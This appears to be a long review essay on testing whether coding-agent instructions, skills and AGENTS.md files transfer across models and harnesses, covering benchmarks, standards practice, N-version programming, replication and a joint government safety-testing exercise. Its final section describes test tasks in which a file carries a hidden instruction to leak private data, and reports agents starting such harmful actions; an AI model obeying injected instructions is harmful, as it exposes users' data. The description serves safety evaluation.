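For these models, the skills raised instruction-following by 11 to 34 points but goal completion by only 3 to 7, so an experiment that measured only goal completion would have missed most of the effect.

The instruction scores aren't quite conformance rates, since they add up points for many small requirements. The researchers acknowledge that taking those requirements from the skills themselves favours the runs with a skill. Some of the gain comes from information the model lacked, such as the new name of a command. A delegation rule like "run the tests" gives the agent less new information, so its effect could be smaller. The researchers also told the agents that relevant skills were installed, which removes much of the delivery problem that users would face.

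Each model ran in only one harness, so the gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 could come from either the model or the harness. The four models in Claude Code are easier to compare. GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 started within three points of each other, but GLM gained 34 points and Kimi 11. Shaposhnikov and colleagues conclude that Kimi doesn't use the skills' content properly. However, in SkillsBench, Kimi K2.6 gained 20.6 points in OpenHands, more than the average configuration. The two benchmarks use different skills and measures, but Kimi's weak result may be specific to its use in Claude Code. Logs of how often it opened the skills there would help determine whether this is the case.

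In *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), agents in three products turned design files into working web pages using the same expert-written skill, which told them to check their work in a preview before major changes. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 recorded a preview in 30 of 32 runs and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 30, but Codex with GPT-5.2 did so in only 5 of 34. A run without any preview can't have followed the rule, so at most 15% of the Codex runs followed it.

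The products didn't offer the same preview, though. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a script ran after each preview and gave the agent instructions on what to fix. Codex had no equivalent feature and returned only the tool's raw output. This difference shouldn't stop an agent from requesting its first preview, but the count for Codex could be too low if the count was based on that script's records.

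An expert who did not know which agent had made each finished page preferred Codex's pages in 57% of comparisons and Claude Code's in 55%, a difference easily explained by chance. Skipping the previews did not noticeably hurt Codex's results relative to Claude Code's.

Gupta and Chandwani also reran three tasks without the skill. On a scale from 1 to 5, the skill raised the rating of the agents' working process by 0.87 in Codex, 0.15 in Claude Code and 0.05 in Gemini CLI. Perhaps the skill adds less where agents already preview their work. But the comparison includes just seven pairs of runs, only two of them in Codex, and Gupta and Chandwani call it underpowered.

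### Models trained on the format

Anthropic introduced the skill format, and Li and colleagues note that Claude was trained to be aware of it. A protocol written as a skill might therefore work better with Claude than with other models because of the format rather than the rules.

The existing results show no clear advantage. In SkillsBench, the four Claude configurations opened a skill in 79% of runs, compared with an average of 73% for all 18 configurations, but their success rose by 12.8 points, less than the overall average of 16.6. In the study by Shaposhnikov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.7 have the highest instruction scores, but GLM 5.1 is only three points behind, and the judge was a Claude model. Neither study isolates the effect of training on the format, because models from different vendors differ in many other ways.

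A direct test would give models from several vendors the same rules, once as a skill and once as plain text in the prompt. In the skill arm, the prompt would name the skill so that every model opens it. If Claude's lead appeared only in that arm, training on the format would be a likely cause. If the lead were the same in both arms, the format would explain little of it.

Tools raise a similar problem. Lee and colleagues cite a project that trained agents with a file editor, a search tool, a shell and a submit command. A model trained this way may do better in a harness with similar tools. Some of these differences may shrink, since harness makers increasingly copy each other. According to *Harness Engineering*, Codex has adopted Claude Code's names for hooks, and OpenHands reads Claude Code's plugin format.

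If one product performs better because its model was trained with that kind of file, a team choosing between products has a good reason to prefer it. But the training is a confound when a protocol's author attributes the resulting advantage to the wording.

### Two crossed designs without results

SkillBuffBench would separate the effects of models from those of harnesses much better than the studies above. Dong and colleagues plan to run 11 models in each of four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Ginkley, which comes from one author's company. Each pair will run without a skill, with a skill a person selected for the task, and with a library from which the agent must choose. The difference between the results of the last two conditions measures how much of the benefit is lost when agents have to find the right skill. Every harness gets the same tools, and the logs record separately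 which skills the harness offered, which the agent loaded and which it used.

The plan includes 3,168 runs, half of them with memory switched off, but only four tasks, all in materials science or biology. Each combination of model, harness, skill condition and memory setting gets 12 runs. The design covers many configurations but shows little about other kinds of work. Its programs mainly score the results, although some also check whether the agent claims more than the evidence supports, which is closer to testing a reporting rule.

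Lee and colleagues' Skill Roulette (November 2026) is a registered report, meaning the researchers fix the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, and it has no results yet. It will test Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in each of Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, mainly to measure how reliably agents open a relevant skill. Of the 20,400 planned runs, 2,160 are baseline runs and the rest test nine hypotheses.

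| What varies | Versions | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in the skill's name and description | 16 combinations | 5,120 |
| Competition from near-duplicate skills | 3 sets of four skills | 960 |
| A name and description that disagree | 6 pairs of task types | 960 |
| Number of skills available | 1, 6, 14 or 140 | 1,280 |
| Instructions against using skills or against the task | 3 kinds in 5 places | 4,800 |
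| Instructions to use skills | 4 levels, with and without a relevant skill | 2,560 |
| Wording of the task | 5 variants | 1,920 |
| Several tasks in one prompt | 4 orders | 320 |
| Presence of a skill for something the task doesn't request | 2 actions, with and without the skill | 320 |

None of the hypotheses predicts a direction. In the first eight, a run counts as a success if the agent opens the skill, whether or not it then follows the instructions. The skills contain only generic text, so there is little to follow. These experiments will help authors who want agents to find their protocol, but they won't measure whether agents follow it.

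The ninth hypothesis is closer to a delegation rule. It concerns whether agents run the test suite or update the code's documentation more often when a skill for that action is available, although the task instructions include neither. With 20 runs per arm in each configuration, the chance of detecting a 25-point difference is only about one in three.

Running GPT in Claude Code or Sonnet in Codex also requires a service that translates between the two companies' interfaces. If agents open fewer skills in those two configurations, the translation may be partly responsible.

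A more serious limitation is that the tasks and skills have to pass the entry test of 60 clean runs in only one configuration, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5. If the agent misses the right skill even once, the researchers may revise the wording and try again. The final wording may therefore suit Claude Code and Sonnet better than the other seven configurations. If Codex with GPT then opened the same skills in only 70% of runs, it would look less reliable, but tuning the wording in Codex might have reversed the result. Collecting new baseline runs afterwards doesn't remove this bias, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

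The hypotheses mostly compare conditions within a configuration, which helps, but the starting rate still affects what the tests can detect. With ten runs, a drop from a baseline of 60 out of 60 is significant if the agent opens the skill in eight or fewer, while a drop from 42 out of 60 is significant only if it opens the skill in about three or fewer. The same change to a description could therefore count as an effect in Claude Code and not in Codex, even if it lowered both rates by 25 points. Requiring the tasks to pass in several configurations, or tuning half of them in Codex, would make the comparison fairer.

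### A one-run result that reversed

In an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the AGENTS.md format, Griffiths tested whether an AGENTS.md file changes what an agent does. She made two identical copies of a real software project and added a twelve-line file to one of them. The file covered things such as which package manager to use and keeping changes within the task. She then had GitHub's Copilot CLI do the same two tasks in each copy.

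She first ran each condition once. On the harder job, the agent with the file took 44% longer and cost 41% more for identical output. When she ran each condition five times and compared the medians, the agent with the file did 9% to 10% better on that job. On the easier job, the file cut the time by 27%, the cost by 24% and the size of the change by 26%.

The reversal is good evidence that single runs are too noisy for comparing time and cost. Five runs per condition is still a small sample. On the harder job, two of the five runs without the file lost time re-exploring the project or ran a build that nobody had requested, while none of the five with the file did. If the file had no effect, both wasteful runs would still be among the five without it 22% of the time. The runs also couldn't show whether the file helps protect certain files, because no agent touched those files in either condition.

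Griffiths describes her results as one data point and invites larger tests. She also argues that a shared file lets a team switch tools without rewriting its instructions. This maintenance advantage doesn't depend on her experiment. But she tested only one agent, so her results can't show that the file would save time in Codex or Claude Code, or even change what their agents do. Repeating the two jobs there would be simple, provided the copy for Claude Code has a CLAUDE.md that imports the file.

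## Independent implementations from one text

A shared instruction file is useful across products only if they all interpret it the same way. One way to test this is to give the text to several implementers, with no other help, and compare what they build. Engineers who write internet standards have relied on a similar test for decades.

### The two-implementations rule

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes specifications that let computers from different makers communicate. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) required at least two independent, interoperable implementations from different code bases before a specification could move beyond the entry level. It defined "interoperable" as functionally equivalent or interchangeable, which is close to what a team wants when it swaps one agent for another.

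The rule applies to every option and feature, and any that lack two working implementations must be removed before the specification can advance. For example, a report on RTP, a protocol for carrying audio and video, found no known implementation of one way of sending the data, and that feature was removed from the specification.

*Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) kept the requirement for two implementations and added that they must be in widespread use. The text must also have no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with the existing ones. Salz and Bradner's 2026 draft of *The Internet Standards Process* would replace both documents but keep these conditions. However, Housley and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of specifications never get this far and remain at the entry level.

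The second implementation is useful because people who implement their own specification can fill its gaps from memory without noticing. Someone else has to guess, and a wrong guess shows up when the two programs fail to work together. *Guidance on Interoperation and Implementation Reports for Advancement to Draft Standard* (Dusseault and Sparks, 2009) therefore calls for implementations by different people at different organisations, using different code and libraries. It allows exceptions if success depended more on the protocol than on "out-of-band understandings or common code". If clarifications on a mailing list helped a lot, the implementation report should mention them.

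Both problems have equivalents in delegation. An out-of-band understanding might be an answer the user typed into the chat or an instruction built into the harness. Common code might be a single harness running both models. If two models in OpenHands both leave unlisted files alone, OpenHands may be the cause. Testing every feature is also demanding. Rule 4 of the running example, on stopping to ask, would count as demonstrated only after two independent agents had faced a missing file and stopped.

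*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) suggests using language models as the implementers. The writer gives the specification to two independent models and compares the visible behaviour of the results. Any difference points to an ambiguity that the writer should fix. For example, if one agent fixing the email bug added an unlisted test file and another didn't, the writer could add "you may create new test files" to rule 1.

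Monperrus's own experiment is a weaker test than this. Claude Code wrote a working program from a 926-word specification of a coding agent, and that program then implemented the same specification. Monperrus checked both programs by hand and found that they met the specification. But Claude Code had built the program that wrote the second implementation, so the two implementations were not independent in the IETF's sense.

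When two implementations disagree, either the text is unclear or one implementer made a mistake, and rereading the clause will often settle which. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two implementers can fill the same gap in the text with the same guess.

### Turning a protocol into code

*Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols* (Emilov, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applies the idea to language models. Changing a communication protocol usually means installing new software on every machine. In Emilov's system, DelftClaw, an agent instead sends the others a Markdown description of the new protocol, and each agent uses a language model to turn it into Python code. This works only if the separately generated programs behave alike.

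Echo, the simplest of the four protocols, requires a program that receives a message to send the text back with an exclamation mark added. The protocol document sets out the message's byte layout in a table but describes the behaviour only in prose. It ends with worked examples that give messages and the exact bytes they should produce. An agent runs these examples before it uses the new program and discards the program if any fail.

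Three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) compiled each of the four protocols ten times at each of three levels of randomness, producing 360 programs. Emilov ran the programs on a small network, sent them scripted messages, including boundary cases, and compared the results with a hand-written reference program. All 360 passed their worked examples and reproduced the reference's documented behaviour. For file transfer, the most complex protocol, the programs had to reassemble a file from its parts and verify it.

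The programs differed more in what they stored. For file transfer, 70% of Opus's programs kept records identical to the reference's, compared with 23% of Sonnet's and none of Haiku's. The document didn't specify the exact form of these records, so the models chose their own field names and added details. This didn't affect communication, because the records never leave the machine. A delegation protocol can likewise leave the headings of a report unspecified, which matters only if a script has to find them.

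Emilov scored only the programs that passed their worked examples, but for these four protocols every program passed. A bigger problem is that many programs were exact copies of each other. Depending on the protocol and the level of randomness, only 3% to 70% of pairs of programs from the same document had different source code. Ninety independent successes per protocol would put the lower 95% bound on the success rate at about 97%, but ninety programs with many copies among them support a weaker claim. Emilov argues that the rates carry no sampling error because they cover every program in the set. That is true of those programs, but a user wants to know how likely a new program is to succeed, and that estimate does carry sampling error.

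Emilov also wrote the reference programs and the test scenarios, so the tests cover the misreadings that Emilov anticipated. All three models came from Anthropic, as did the model that helped design the document format and write the experiment's code. The result is good evidence that a carefully written text can produce the same behaviour from three Claude models, but it provides no evidence about GPT or Gemini.

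### Protocols that the models wrote

In a second experiment, the models wrote the protocols themselves, either from scratch or by extending a fixed base. The model that wrote each of the 720 documents compiled it twice, and a different Claude model compiled it once. The table shows how often two programs from the same document behaved alike.

| Protocol | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
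| Echo | 96% | 84% |
| Content | 86% | 76% |
| Payment | 92% | 92% |
| File transfer | 79% | 24% |

With about 180 documents per protocol, the margin of error on the difference for payment is roughly five or six points, so changing the model probably did not have a large effect on payment. The 55-point drop for file transfer is far too large to be due to chance.

Emilov concludes that a group of agents using one model is safe, while a mixed group should expect trouble with the hardest protocols. "Safe" seems too strong, since a fifth of same-model pairs disagreed on file transfer. The warning about hard protocols is plausible but is based on a single protocol. Length doesn't explain the pattern, since the reference document for payment defines as many messages as the one for file transfer and more items to keep track of. Echo is the simplest of the four protocols, yet agreement on it fell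 by 12 points.

The comparison also mixes up two possible causes. In a same-model pair, the model that wrote the document produced both programs, while in a different-model pair it produced one and another model produced the other. Claude models may read file-transfer protocols differently. Or the document may omit assumptions that the model made while writing it and made again when compiling it. Having the other model compile the text twice would help to separate these explanations. If its two programs agreed with each other but not with those of the model that wrote the document, the models would have different but consistent readings. If its two programs also disagreed with each other, the text would be unclear to anyone but the model that wrote it. People who draft a delegation protocol with Claude's help and then test it on Claude face the same problem.

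The filter matters more here, because only 84% to 89% of these programs passed their worked examples. Emilov describes the filter for the fixed protocols. If it also applied here, the table overstates how often two agents could use a newly written protocol together. With a pass rate of 87%, the 79% for file transfer would fall to between 60% and 69%, depending on how often the two programs fail together. However, these failures are visible, and the agents can go back to exchanging plain messages.

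With the reference document for file transfer, programs from all three models showed the same documented behaviour. With documents the models had written for the same kind of job, programs from different models agreed only 24% of the time. Both experiments used the same models, so the most likely cause of the difference is the text. The comparison is imperfect because the model-written versions also had different features and there was no reference program to compare them with. Still, it suggests that better wording can remove much of the effect of changing the model.

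### From code compiled once to prose read on every run

In DelftClaw, a model reads the protocol once and turns it into a program that applies it from then on, whereas a coding agent interprets its instructions anew on every job. Suppose a model misreads a rule 5% of the time. If 100 agents each compile the rule into code, about 95 will always follow it and five will always break it, and testing against good worked examples can catch those five before anyone relies on them. If 100 agents instead read the rule afresh on each job, every one of them will break it about 5% of the time, and each has a 64% chance of breaking it at least once over 20 jobs. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but testing an agent beforehand can't remove the errors when it rereads the rule each time.

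Compilation is also an easier setting. The model's only task is to implement the one document it is given. A coding agent gets the same rule alongside the harness's instructions and perhaps hours of command output, and following the rule may prevent it from finishing the job. Emilov's 100% is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would stop and ask for a missing file.

The evidence about meaning transfers better. If models turn a clause into programs that behave differently, agents that read the clause directly will probably differ too. This suggests an easy test for a delegation protocol. Its author asks models from several vendors to each write a script that checks for violations of rule 1, then runs all the scripts on the same invented list of changed files. If one script flags a new test file and another accepts it, the rule needs another sentence. The method suits rules about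 visible actions, but not rule 3, which takes judgement to check.

Worked examples could also transfer. A protocol might include the case "the list names users.py, which does not exist; make no edits and ask which file was meant". A team could then try each new model on such cases before adopting it. Each case would need many runs, because the agent may read the rule differently each time. Agents might also learn the example too narrowly and stop for a missing file but not for an empty one.

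### Whether separate programmers make separate mistakes

A test with two implementers relies on the assumption that they won't both make the same mistake. Software engineers examined this assumption in the 1980s because of a method called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. Voting works well only if the programs tend to fail on different inputs.

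*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a trusted program.

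The programs were individually very reliable, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with an expected 127 if failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them.

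One of these faults was in the check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped debug.

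Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper covers only one small application and says that voting may still help, though by less than the theory predicts. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* adds that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

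### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 models in five harnesses: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 also passed all of a million further tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of these tests, whereas 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently.

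Changing the harness made little difference to how often failures matched. Among pairs of failing programs from different harnesses, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same harness. These counts imply that 16 of the programs all failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the failures came from one mistake. Two conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If the points are nearly in a line, the circle through them can be enormous, even though a circle about as wide as the distance between the outer two would contain all three.

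Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems too strong for the circle mistake, where the question was clear and the geometry was wrong. Their case is better for two conditions about angles, where the text allows two calculations that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers after rounding. Knight and Leveson had also found faults in comparing angles, but they blamed programmers' poor understanding of numerical analysis. Whether this kind of fault counts as a gap in the specification depends on how much knowledge its author can expect of readers. Shape of Code reports no known published study that tests how much sharing a specification contributes to common mistakes.

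Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very poor program accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would be 173. The groups that failed at all failed on about 416 tests on average, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. Voting therefore removed most of the isolated errors but had almost no effect on the shared one.

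None of the 11 accepted programs from Codex, which ran only GPT models, had any failures, so not every vendor's models made the circle mistake. Comparing Claude's program with GPT's could have exposed it, but comparing Claude's with Gemini's might not have. This evidence comes from a single problem with one attempt per configuration, and the specification is old enough that solutions may have been in the training data.

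### What agreement between vendors is worth

Models from different companies also share errors on ordinary test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that chose their wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has disclosed a connection between the models. That pair was extreme, but substantial agreement was common, and higher among more accurate models.

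The last finding is a reason for caution about today's stronger models, but it could also have a less worrying explanation. Accurate models get few easy questions wrong, so their remaining errors may be concentrated on questions with a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. The study also looked at older models' answers to questions, and agents' behavior under a protocol may be more or less correlated than those answers.

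A calculation shows why the correlation matters. Suppose half of a protocol's clauses are clear, so all models agree on them, and the other half have two equally natural readings. On an ambiguous clause, independent models each choose a reading at random. Correlated models all share one reading 80% of the time, because of similar training, and otherwise each choose at random. If every vendor's model reads a clause the same way, the probability that the clause is clear is as follows.

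| Vendors in agreement | Independent models | Correlated models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 53% |
| 5 | 94% | 55% |

Before the test, the probability was 50%. Agreement between five independent models is strong evidence that the text is clear, but agreement between five correlated models hardly changes the estimate. Disagreement is equally informative in both columns because, in this example, models disagree only when a clause is ambiguous.

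How much this matters depends on the claim. A team that wants agents to behave the same way after it switches vendors benefits from a shared reading, whatever its source. But the shared reading may not be what the protocol's author meant. If every model treats an empty file as permission to write its contents, an agent from a second vendor will repeat the mistake, and a model from a third vendor that grades the work may accept it. The agreement could also disappear when one vendor changes how it trains its models, even if the protocol's text stays the same.

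Adding more vendors is therefore a slow way to find the remaining gaps. Knight and Leveson found that their programmers gave very similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest, and suggested that such parts may lead different people to the same faults. For a delegation protocol, the difficult cases probably include empty files, new files that the list doesn't mention and test suites that fail before the agent has changed anything. If the protocol's author decides the right response to each case in advance, comparing the agents' actions with it will expose a mistake even when every model makes it.

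## What counts as independent replication

When a protocol's author also writes the tasks, runs the agents and grades the responses, a good result may depend on choices that nobody else would make. Other people can check the result by anything from rerunning the author's scripts to building a new study from the text alone. Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" for all of these checks, and not always in the same sense.

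### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) puts badges on papers whose results other people have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines a result as reproduced if another group obtains it with the author's own artifacts, such as code and data, and as replicated if the group uses artifacts it developed completely independently. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines a third term, repeatability, as researchers' ability to reliably redo their own work. Until 2020, ACM used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. It swapped them to match other fields but did not change papers it had already published, so a badge printed on a paper from 2019 has the opposite meaning.

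The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproducing a result from replicating it by whether the data are new, rather than by who does the study. Reproducing a result means getting it again from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replicating it means getting consistent results from a study that collects its own data. Generalizability is defined separately, as the extent to which results apply in other contexts or populations.

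The two schemes disagree about some of the most common checks on agents, because every new run of an agent produces new data.

| Check | ACM | National Academies |
|---|---|---|
| The author runs the study again | Repetition | Replication |
| An outsider recalculates the rates from the author's logs | Reproduction | Reproduction |
| An outsider runs the author's kit again | Reproduction | Replication |
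| An outsider builds new tasks and graders | Replication | Replication |
| Someone tries another vendor's model | No separate term | Test of generalizability |

Under the National Academies' wording, a protocol's author could rerun a script and claim a replication. A stricter definition suits delegation protocols better: an independent replication is a repeat by people who did not write the protocol and who control their own tasks, runs and grading.

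### What can change between the original and the repeat

It is more informative to list what changed than to argue about the label.

| What changes | What a matching result supports |
|---|---|
| Team | The result doesn't need the author's unwritten knowledge |
| Tasks | The rules work on jobs the author didn't have in mind |
| Code | No bug in the author's scripts produced the result |
| Harness | The text works without the first harness's own instructions and blocks |
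| Model family | The text works with another vendor's training |
| Grader | The result doesn't depend on one judge's reading of a rule |
| Funding and access | The result doesn't depend on someone with a stake in it |

Changing the harness or the model family tests whether the claims about conduct and cause extend to other configurations. The other changes mostly test whether those claims were true in the original configuration. Testing the claim about benefit also requires new reviewers, since one team's reviewers may save time with a report format that another team's reviewers would ignore.

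Someone who changes everything at once gets strong support if the result holds, but learns little about the cause if it doesn't.

### Three repeats of the four-rule protocol

Suppose the person who wrote the four rules tests them with a Claude model in OpenCode. They do 100 runs with each rule's text and 100 without it, and the text raises the share of reports that state known limitations from 40% to 90%.

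The author could rerun the same tasks with the same checking script in OpenCode with a GPT model. This would test whether the effect extends to a second vendor. But if the script only looks for a heading called "Known limitations", it will inflate the effect for both vendors. The author could also adjust the script when GPT phrases something unexpectedly, and may be more willing to do so when the change improves the result.

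In another, an outsider downloads the author's kit and runs it with the same model and the same version of OpenCode. This can show that the original result was luck, that the author left out some runs, or that the kit is missing a file. It can't expose the faulty script, because the outsider is using it too. It also has to happen before the vendor retires the model.

In the most demanding replication, an outsider receives only the four rules. She writes new tasks (perhaps a data-cleaning job with a missing table), decides what counts as stating a limitation, and finds people to grade the reports. If she begins with Claude in OpenCode, a change of vendor can't explain a failure. If she misreads rule 1 by counting a new test file as a violation, that is evidence about how well the author wrote it, because users will also have only the text.

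The people involved need to set a criterion for success for each repeat before the runs begin. An earlier version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* asks for agreement within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, with no difference large enough to change the paper's main claims. For a rerun of the kit, the tolerance should at least cover the differences expected by chance. Two studies of this size would differ by more than 16 points about 5% of the time even if the true effect were 50 points in both. A rerun that finds an effect of 36 points is therefore no reason to suspect the author.

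The other two repeats change the model or the tasks, so there is less reason to expect the same number. A better criterion is the smallest effect that would make the rule worth including, say 20 points. A repeat succeeds if its whole 95% interval lies above 20 points and fails if the whole interval lies below.

| Without the text | With the text | Effect | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
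| 40% | 90% | 50 | 39 to 61 | Success |
| 40% | 70% | 30 | 17 to 43 | Inconclusive |
| 40% | 45% | 5 | −9 to 19 | Failure |
| 90% | 97% | 7 | 0 to 14 | Untested |

The last row would count as a failure by the arithmetic alone, but a 20-point effect was impossible there. The plan should classify a rule as untested if agents already follow it in more than 80% of runs without the text. For rule 4, it should also limit needless questions, for example to 10% of the runs in which no file is missing. It should also specify whether the protocol fails if one of the four rules fails, because the author will be tempted to say afterwards that it doesn't.

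### Whether it matters who does the repeat

The best-known evidence comes from psychology. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, searched the 100 leading psychology journals back to 1900 and read 500 of the articles that used the term "replication". Replications were significantly less likely to succeed if they shared no author with the original study. Yong (2012), in *Psychologists do some soul-searching*, reports success rates of 92% with an original author and 65% without. The original scientists ran about half of the replications.

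A later study of education research found a similar gap and divided it more finely. According to AERA's *Study Details Shortage of Replication in Education Research* (2014), a press release from the American Educational Research Association, 88.7% of repeats succeeded when the original authors published them alongside the original finding. The rate was 70.6% when at least one of those authors took part in a repeat published separately, and 54% for entirely new teams. (Makel and Plucker also carried out this study, so it is itself a repeat with overlapping authors.)

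Bias may explain these gaps, but authors may also leave failed repeats unpublished, which would explain why success is most common for repeats reported in the original paper. *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* provides some evidence of unpublished work. In that survey, 874 people had tried to replicate their own published studies. Of these, 43% had failed at least once, and only 36% had published their most recent attempt. The survey covers a different field and doesn't show that the unpublished attempts were the failures, but it gives reason to doubt that the published success rate of 92% reflects all attempts.

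Outsiders may also choose weaker findings to repeat. *Psychology, replication & beyond* compares several large replication projects with success rates from 30% to 77%. The organisers of the project with the highest rate had knowingly included some findings that others had already replicated. If sceptics mostly repeat results they doubt, their replications will fail more often than the original authors' replications, even when everyone is equally careful.

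A third explanation is that outsiders lack the skill to run the experiment properly. Protzko and Schooler (2020), in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, studied 100 scientists who had each tried to replicate one of five studies, and found that those with a higher h-index, a measure based on citations, did no better. Citations are a poor measure of skill at one particular experiment, so the result weakens the explanation without ruling it out.

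The effect may also be real but depend on conditions that only the original team knows how to create. In that case, findings that had already held up in several versions of an experiment should replicate more often when other teams repeat them. Kunert (2016), in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, tested this with data from a project that had repeated 100 psychology findings, and found that they did not replicate more often. This weakens the case of papers that offer several experiments by the same team as reassurance.

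The size of the psychology gap is uncertain too. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging*, a re-examination of the 2012 work, found that searching databases for the word misses over 80% of the articles whose authors identify a replication. The 500 articles may therefore be unrepresentative, so 27 points is not a reliable discount to apply to an author's result. Giving a protocol author's own repeats less weight than an outsider's is still reasonable, particularly when nobody committed in advance to publishing them.

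A replication that shares no authors with the original may not be independent either. Among 177 replication studies reviewed in *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines*, 9% shared an author with the original, and another 25% reported contact with the original team. An outsider who emails the protocol's author to ask whether rule 1 allows new files belongs in the second group. Her report should mention the exchange, as the IETF asks of implementers who needed clarifications.

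### Nine institutes, one exercise

In July 2025 an international network of government AI safety institutes tested agents together to improve testing methods rather than to rank models. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which had two strands and involved institutes or offices from eight countries and the European Commission.

| | Leakage and fraud | Cybersecurity |
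|---|---|---|
| Lead | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Tasks | Mostly adapted from public benchmarks, plus ten written by Kenya | Two public benchmarks |
| Main runs | Singapore | United Kingdom, EU AI Office, Australia |
| Own variations | France, Korea | The same three institutes |
| Grading or analysis | Every institute annotated one to three languages | The same three, with Kenya, Canada and Korea |

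In the leakage and fraud strand, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In a typical task, the agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. Singapore wrote the annotation guides and ran all of the main tests on its own platform, in one simple harness, once per model and language. Nine institutes took part, but the independent work in this strand was mostly reading the transcripts.

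That was enough to expose disagreements about what counts as safe conduct. Annotators differed over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some marked every run as a pass or a fail, while others readily marked runs as impossible to assess. Another problem was very close to rule 4. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification. Humans failed them for having started, but some judge models passed them because they hadn't finished. Depending on the language, the better judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%.

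Even simple figures varied with who calculated them. The larger model's pass rate in English is 57.1% in Canada's appendix on Farsi and 60% in France's appendix on French. The two teams may have treated unassessable runs differently, since leaving out eight of the 156 runs would account for the gap.

Canada's annotators also found that a higher pass rate could be misleading. The smaller model scored 8 points higher on sensitive information in Farsi than in English. But they saw in the transcripts that agents often started the harmful action in Farsi and couldn't operate the translated tools well enough to complete it, which an automatic score would have recorded as better conduct. The annotators expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as the models improve.

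The cybersecurity strand is closer to a reproduction in ACM's sense. Three institutes used the same two open models, the same benchmarks and a common baseline of temperature 0.7 (which controls how random a model's output is), ten attempts per task, and the same tools and token limit. They then varied different settings. Higher temperatures reduced one model's success rate but hardly affected the other's. Seah and colleagues suggest that this was because the second model's settings also kept it from choosing very unlikely words, while the first model had no such limits. The institutes had matched temperature but not these limits, which interact with it.

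The two models also differed in when they stopped. One used the tool provided for giving up in about 40% of its failed runs. The other used it in under 10%, and on the harder benchmark it usually continued until it ran out of tokens. The harness and the prompt were the same, so this difference probably comes from the models or their settings.

Because the teams shared materials, they also shared any faults in them. One task told agents to use a file called encrypt.txt, but the file on the machine was encrypt.py, and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another institute running the same task would have met the same error. The teams found it by reading transcripts. The report's list of key findings also attributes the temperature result to the wrong model, which readers can discover by comparing the list with the charts, without running any tests.

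### Who designs the test and who can run it

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, use this exercise and two earlier ones to distinguish two kinds of control. Design authority is control over what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. They also divide design authority into setting the framework and contributing content to one that others have set.

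Kenya's staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. Singapore's platform ran the tasks, and Singapore's guides and metrics determined the scores. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Canada is a high-income country, so money alone doesn't explain this. In the cybersecurity strand, by contrast, the EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

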